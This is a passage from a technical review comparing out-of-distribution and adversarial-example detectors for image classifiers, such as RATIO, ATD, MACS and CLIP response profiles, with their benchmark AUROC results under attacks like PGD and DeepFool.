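Testing with a single attack would have understated the new method's error rate. On house numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all the attacks combined.

### Confidence that comes with visible features

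Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied the worst-case search to both training photographs and outliers. Their method, RATIO, teaches the network to keep the labels of attacked photographs and to spread its probability evenly on attacked outliers. On CIFAR-10, the version they recommend labelled 93.5% of photographs correctly, and 70.5% after attacks of L2 length up to 0.5. (Wu and colleagues' later classifier does better.) For outliers altered by up to 1.0, RATIO's AUROC was 84.3%, compared with 57.4% for a network with adversarial training alone and 1.6% for an ordinary one.

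In the same experiment, ACET, retrained with photographs as outliers, had a robust accuracy of 52.3% on CIFAR-10, although it never trained on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to ignore small changes to outliers also ignores them in other images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, trained on altered versions of both the training images and the outliers, and report AUROC improvements of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100.

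Augustin and colleagues then altered images to maximise RATIO's confidence in a class. With an ordinary network, this adds something like fine noise. With RATIO, it added recognisable features of the class, such as pointed ears for cats, antlers for deer, and wheels for cars and trucks. Adversarial training alone also produced such features, but when the starting image was an outlier, the network often reached high confidence before they were visible. RATIO's confidence tended to rise only after they had appeared.

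If that held in general, maximising confidence would stop producing fooling images, because people would be able to see the predicted class. The evidence is far from enough to show this, since it consists mostly of example pictures that the researchers judged themselves. The searches also started from photographs, which already contain shapes that could become ears or wheels, and starting from static might give a different result. Features of the new class already appeared after L2 changes of 1.0, so Augustin and colleagues question whether a network should be expected to keep its original label beyond that distance.

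### A test on the evolved images

Few of these experiments used the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier did so in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025). Their outlier score is the energy of an image,

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where the z's are the logits. Energy depends on the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (−6, −9, −10) give the same confidence, but energies of −4.1 and 5.9, and the detector treats the higher energy as more unusual.

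The training outliers were about 10,000 distorted pictures from a generator trained on CIFAR. Before each use, a single gradient step lowered a picture's energy, so that the network scored it as more normal, and the network was then trained on it with the usual outlier exposure loss. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight sets of outliers was 96.8%, compared with 93.8% for outlier exposure without the gradient step and 86.9% without either. Replacing the gradient step with random noise gave 96.6%, so the step added almost nothing over noise on CIFAR-10. It added more on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 93.7% with the step and 91.1% with noise.

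Besides the evolved images, the eight sets contained textures, photographs, and Gaussian and uniform noise. Botschen and colleagues ranked the sets from least to most similar to the CIFAR-100 photographs and put the evolved images sixth, closer than textures or noise. But the test used fixed images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against other networks, so a new search against the trained network might well succeed. The only attack Botschen and colleagues report is a single gradient step on outliers, which is much weaker than PGD, and they give no results for altered CIFAR photographs. Performance became significantly worse when they also altered the normal training photographs.

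### Which kind of image each method helps with

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The accuracy column gives the difference in accuracy from an ordinary network in the same experiment, or a range where several experiments measured it. Robust accuracy is for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.

| Training | Adversarial examples | Images optimised from noise | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
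| Outlier exposure | 0% robust accuracy | All passed as normal | −0.1 to +0.9 |
| ACET | 52.3% robust accuracy | None passed | −2.1 to +0.4 |
| CCU | No figure | None passed, with a guarantee | −0.2 to +1.5 |
| GOOD-80 | No figure | AUROC of at least 95.3% | 0 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 68.4% error at an L∞ limit of 0.03 | None passed | −1.8 |
| RATIO | 70.5% robust accuracy | No separate figure | −2.6 |
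| Adversarial outlier exposure | No figure | No separate figure | −0.2 |

(The largest loss for ACET comes from a comparison in which it had a smaller network than the others, so the training may not be the whole cause.)

Lowering confidence around outliers does little harm because it rarely conflicts with labelling photographs correctly. The exception was GOOD-100, where some outliers showed the same subjects as the training photographs, and detection suffered but accuracy did not. Constraining the network around the photographs themselves does more harm, and the harm grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, RATIO's accuracy was 74.4%, about seven points below that of an ordinary network.

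## Comparisons across many detectors and attacks

Designers usually choose the network, attacks and perturbation limit for testing their own detectors, so published scores are hard to compare. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tests many detectors, including several designed to resist attack, under the same protocol.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues thought that earlier tests had been too easy, because some designers had attacked only the classifier and others had allowed only tiny changes. For example, Chen, Li and colleagues had tested ALOE, their method of training on altered photographs and altered outliers, with changes of at most 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD directly on the outlier score, with changes of up to 8/255.

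The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of outliers such as digits, scenes, birds and flowers. Attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs are meant to make the detector reject them, and attacks on outliers are meant to make it accept them. Most of the networks had four possible scores (confidence, OpenMax and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance), and the table uses whichever did best when both kinds of image were attacked.

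| Network or training method | No attack | Photographs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, no protection | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| Vision transformer, no protection | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 77.1% | 42.9% | 52.7% | 23.2% |
| HAT (adversarial training that costs less accuracy) | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| OSAD (adds layers that remove perturbations) | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
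| AOE (adds unaltered outliers) | 79.7% | 52.8% | 58.6% | 29.8% |
| ALOE (adds altered outliers) | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD (their own method) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

All 26 earlier versions in the comparison fell below 50% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when both kinds of image were attacked. The transformer with the ordinary Mahalanobis score had the best result without an attack, 99.5%, but fell to 0.0% under this attack.

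Attacking both normal images and outliers lowers AUROC so much because AUROC compares pairs of images, one of each kind. Suppose normal images score 3, outliers score 5, and an attack can shift any score by 1.5. Attacking only the outliers lowers their scores to 3.5, and the AUROC is still 100%. If the attacker also raises the normal images to 4.5, every pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0%. An attacker who wants a detector to accept one outlier doesn't need to alter normal images, so the column for attacked outliers better reflects that threat.

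Detection performance also depended on which model the attack targeted. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier, hardly lower than without an attack, but 54.4% when it targeted the detector. OSAD's designers had tested it only against attacks on the classifier.

ATD, the new method, uses a network trained with HAT to extract features from each image. A generator produces synthetic outlier features, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these, and the features of real food photographs, from the features of CIFAR-10 images. During this training, PGD perturbs the real images but not the generated features.

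Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from the HAT features. With features from an ordinary network, its AUROC when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. With HAT features but no attacks during the discriminator's training, it was still 51.1%. On CIFAR-100 the full method reached 55.3%, barely above guessing. The attack on ATD took 100 steps from a single random starting point, so a stronger attack might lower these figures.

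Protecting either normal images or outliers from attack can also leave the other vulnerable. ATOM, an earlier method that trains on altered outliers but unaltered photographs, had an AUROC of 72.8% on CIFAR-100 when the outliers were attacked and 8.9% when the photographs were. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that the two aims conflict. In their two-dimensional example, protecting normal points moved the decision boundary away from those points, while protecting outliers moved it closer to the normal points.

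### Should a detector reject an altered photograph?

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "adversarial robustness" for a detector. The first is that it flags adversarial examples. The second is that it still flags an OOD image after someone has altered the image to evade detection.

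A detector that is good at rejecting slightly altered outliers can be bad at detecting adversarial examples, and vice versa. If a detector's score hardly moves when an image changes slightly, it will keep rejecting the altered outliers. But it will also give an adversarial example almost the same score as the original photograph, so its AUROC for telling them apart will be about 50%. A detector that reacts strongly to small perturbations may catch adversarial examples, but an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity to make an outlier look normal.

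The two groups also disagree about whether a detector should reject an altered photograph. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reason that a small perturbation doesn't change what an image shows, so they count rejecting an altered CIFAR-10 photograph as an error. Lorenz and colleagues also start from the principle that an image and its slightly altered version are either both normal or both OOD, yet they count accepting an adversarial example as an error.

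One way to resolve this disagreement is to check whether the classifier labels the altered image correctly. Rejecting an adversarial example prevents a wrong label. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD's detector, the classifier still labelled 77.7% of the altered photographs correctly, and rejecting those would be a false alarm. A score that measures distance from the training data doesn't depend on whether the label is right, so it can't be expected to separate the mislabelled images from the correctly labelled ones.

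Fooling images made with gradients are altered outliers, because the attacker starts from static or another image outside the training distribution. But the attacker can change that image by any amount, so a test that limits the change to 8/255 covers only the fooling images closest to the starting image.

Lorenz and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example adds the condition that the classifier must rely on different parts of the image after the perturbation. They checked this with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map of the regions that influence a network's choice. The maps often shifted, though many of those for DeepFool examples stayed nearly the same. The condition is a very weak test because any difference between the two maps satisfies it.

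### Sixteen detectors and four fixed attacks

Lorenz and colleagues then tested 16 detectors from OpenOOD, all of them post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier. OpenOOD is a standard benchmark suite that covers natural changes, such as new subjects and image corruption, but not attacks. The attacks in the study targeted only the classifier, so the results concern adversarial examples, not altered outliers.

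PGD and FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. The other two attacks were DeepFool and masked PGD. Masked PGD altered one small square of the image without any limit, so people can see the change. PGD changed the predicted label at least 99.8% of the time, but FGSM did so for only 59% of CIFAR-10 images.

The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 for six of the detectors. SCALE, the newest of the 16, rescales the network's features.

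| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| SCALE | 0.2% | 66.3% | 57.8% | 6.9% |

Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 5% or less on PGD examples. This is probably because PGD produces very confident predictions, which lead these detectors to score the altered images as more normal than real photographs.

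An AUROC near zero means that the detector scores the adversarial image as more normal than the real one in nearly every pair, so its scores still separate the two. A detector that also rejected images for looking too normal would catch most of these PGD examples. But this wouldn't help much with DeepFool, because most of the detectors scored its examples fairly close to real photographs. An attacker could also evade such a detector by stopping PGD once the network's confidence reached an ordinary level.

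Only the two Mahalanobis scores did well against PGD on ImageNet, and neither did well against every attack. The ordinary version was almost perfect on PGD examples but no better than guessing on DeepFool examples. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC for PGD was 84.5%, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal photographs, it missed 47.8% of the altered ones. Lee and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 99.9% for the score on FGSM examples, compared with 79.2% here. Their perturbations were about eight times as large, which probably explains part of the gap.

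Lorenz and colleagues see a basic conflict, in which detectors work well on natural outliers or on adversarial examples but rarely on both. Their experiments measured only the attacks, so the evidence on natural outliers comes from earlier benchmarks. They propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. PGD qualifies, but FGSM doesn't, because it takes only one step.
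2. Go beyond a small network trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Explain how the detector counters the attack, including an attack that approximates any gradients the detector hides.
4. Test adaptive attacks, or attacks that turn outliers into apparently normal images.

They ask designers to reach at least level 1, even for detectors meant only for natural outliers. They don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal of OOD detection. For someone choosing a detector, failing at level 1 is more informative than passing, because many detectors that stopped fixed attacks later failed against adaptive ones.

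### Comparing what happens at every layer

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a single score for detecting OOD inputs, adversarial examples and ordinary classification errors. The method, MACS, checks whether an image follows the usual path through the network for its predicted class.

MACS first compresses the input to each chosen layer, keeping the directions to which the layer's weights respond most strongly. It then groups the compressed training images into clusters and records how often each class occurs in each cluster. Suppose a new image belongs 80% to a cluster in which 90% of the training images are cats, and 20% to one in which 30% are. That layer's estimate for "cat" is

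0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The estimates for all classes at all layers form a map of the network's decision. MACS builds a typical map for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity between the new image's map and the typical map for its predicted class. If a cat image is altered so that the network classifies it as a dog, but only the last few layers give estimates that point to dog and most still point to cat, its map should match the typical dog map poorly.

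Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with four fixed attacks limited to 8/255. They counted only attacks that changed a correct label. Nobody knows in advance what will go wrong with an input, so they also set a single threshold for each detector that accepted 95% of correctly classified photographs. The table shows the share of each kind of problem that the detectors missed when used with a vision transformer. Feature squeezing compares the network's output for an image with its outputs for filtered copies.

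| Detector | Wrongly labelled photographs | Photographs of places | House numbers | CW | DeepFool | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 55% | 40% | 34% | 30% | 23% | 51% | 53% |
| Feature squeezing | 75% | 51% | 20% | 16% | 43% | 37% | 48% |
| Softmax confidence | 57% | 49% | 34% | 30% | 30% | 69% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 83% | 11% | 55% | 82% | 54% | 64% | 61% |

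MACS had the most consistent results across attacks of the four detectors, but it still missed about half of the BIM and PGD examples. Confidence detected CW and DeepFool examples much better than BIM and PGD examples. Capelli and colleagues had set CW and DeepFool to stop soon after the label changed, while BIM and PGD continue until the network is confident.

They also tested a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers and needs example outliers to weight them. With the transformer, its AUROC was 99% when it was tuned and tested on photographs of places, but 3% on the same photographs when it was tuned on house numbers. With the other network, VGG16, the AUROC was 99% in both cases. MACS avoids this risk because it needs no example outliers.

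No attack in these tests took MACS into account. Its calculations at test time are smooth functions of the network's activations, so an attacker with access to the network could include the score in the search. The attack would have to reproduce the usual pattern at many layers, which may be harder than matching one, but *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* describes a similar attack.

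### The same distance for images and text

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the Mahalanobis score to text as well as images in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. They use it to look for adversarial images, text written by language models, watermarks in such text, and false statements. They give each class of normal data its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues assumed a single matrix for all classes.

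The framework estimates these matrices with a standard statistical method, the minimum covariance determinant. The method searches n examples for the h that form the most compact cloud, then computes the mean and covariance from those alone. One version discards whole examples, and another discards individual feature values.

This protects the detector against bad reference data. If each class has 1,000 examples and the method keeps 750, up to 250 corrupted examples per class cannot push the estimates arbitrarily far. The theorem does not protect against an attacker who alters the image the detector is checking.

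Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on images attacked with FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool on CIFAR, and with a diffusion-based version of PGD on ImageNet. They report the scores as colours in a heat map, which mainly shows how the detectors rank. The new detectors matched or beat the older Mahalanobis score and LID in the easier cases, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the older Mahalanobis score against CW and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues suspect that estimating so many covariances together became unstable. These tests didn't include OOD images, so the framework is unified in the sense that it covers both images and text, not both adversarial examples and fooling images.

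### Profiles of answers to many prompts

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, uses CLIP to score how well each image matches 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. Its detector reduces the 70 scores to 43 measurements, such as the average for each category, the distance from the typical scores of clean images, and the change when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. A small network trained on clean and adversarial images combines these measurements.

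Against fixed attacks, the detector's AUROC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95% across three data sets and three versions of CLIP. When trained only on PGD examples, the detector still reached an AUROC of at least 90.1% on four other attacks. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.04 on two of the data sets, slightly more than the usual limit of 8/255, and by up to 0.03 on the third.

Ordinary confidence was sometimes as good as the new detector. On Tiny-ImageNet with one version of CLIP, it did better on four of the five attacks, with an AUROC of 99.98% against 99.52% for CW. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the new detector was far better, with an AUROC of 98.0% for PGD, compared with 67.4% using ordinary confidence.

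The study also includes attacks that account for the detector. The table compares the two kinds of attack for CLIP models with the same basic design. The flow attack slightly shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Images | Attack | AUROC, fixed attack | AUROC, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 99.6% | 78.6% |
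| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10 | CW | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10 | Flow | 99.5% | 84.1% |

In the same test, a Mahalanobis detector averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% on STL-10. The attacks may have been weak, because Borji had evaded a Mahalanobis detector completely, although with a different network and much larger changes to the images. The new detector's scores are therefore best treated as upper limits. Like the framework by Zhang and colleagues, the new detector was not tested on OOD images in these experiments.

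### The missing fooling images

None of the five studies includes fooling images. Their outliers are photographs, digits or corrupted pictures, and their attacks start from such images. Lorenz and colleagues list the data sets that the designers of the 16 post-hoc detectors used in their largest experiments. Their list includes adversarial examples for only one detector, the Mahalanobis score, and the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues for none.

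The evolved images are easy to get, since the software library pytorch-ood can download a set from ten runs of the pattern search, with 1,000 images per run (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fooling*). The set contains patterns but not static. The main results in the tests by Bendale and Boult and by Botschen and colleagues combine evolved images with other images, so they give no separate score for evolved images to compare across detectors.

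Running more detectors on this set would supply such scores. A harder test would evolve new images against each network and its detector together.

### From benchmarks to working services

The five studies also used stored image collections rather than traffic from a working service. Sehwag and colleagues did attack a commercial system, Clarifai, but they tested a classifier and did not measure an outlier detector.

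Two of the studies report running times, which matter to a service that handles many images. MACS roughly doubled the time needed to process an image with the vision transformer, and feature squeezing took about 180 times as long as the network alone. The response-profile detector needed 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for plain confidence, mainly because it runs CLIP on four versions of every image.

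False alarms are harder to predict. Capelli and colleagues set their thresholds to reject 5% of correctly classified photographs. With the transformer, the MACS threshold rejected 19% of photographs with the mildest corruption and 43% of those with the strongest. They count these rejections as successes because the images have been altered. For a service whose users upload blurred or noisy pictures, many of these rejections might be mistakes, at least where the classifier still gives the right label.

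The benefit also depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of a million images were PGD examples and the rest were clean photographs that the classifier labels correctly, MACS would stop about 47 of the attacks and reject about 50,000 of the clean photographs. The benchmarks can't measure how common attacks are in a working service, or how quickly attackers would change their methods once the service began rejecting their images.
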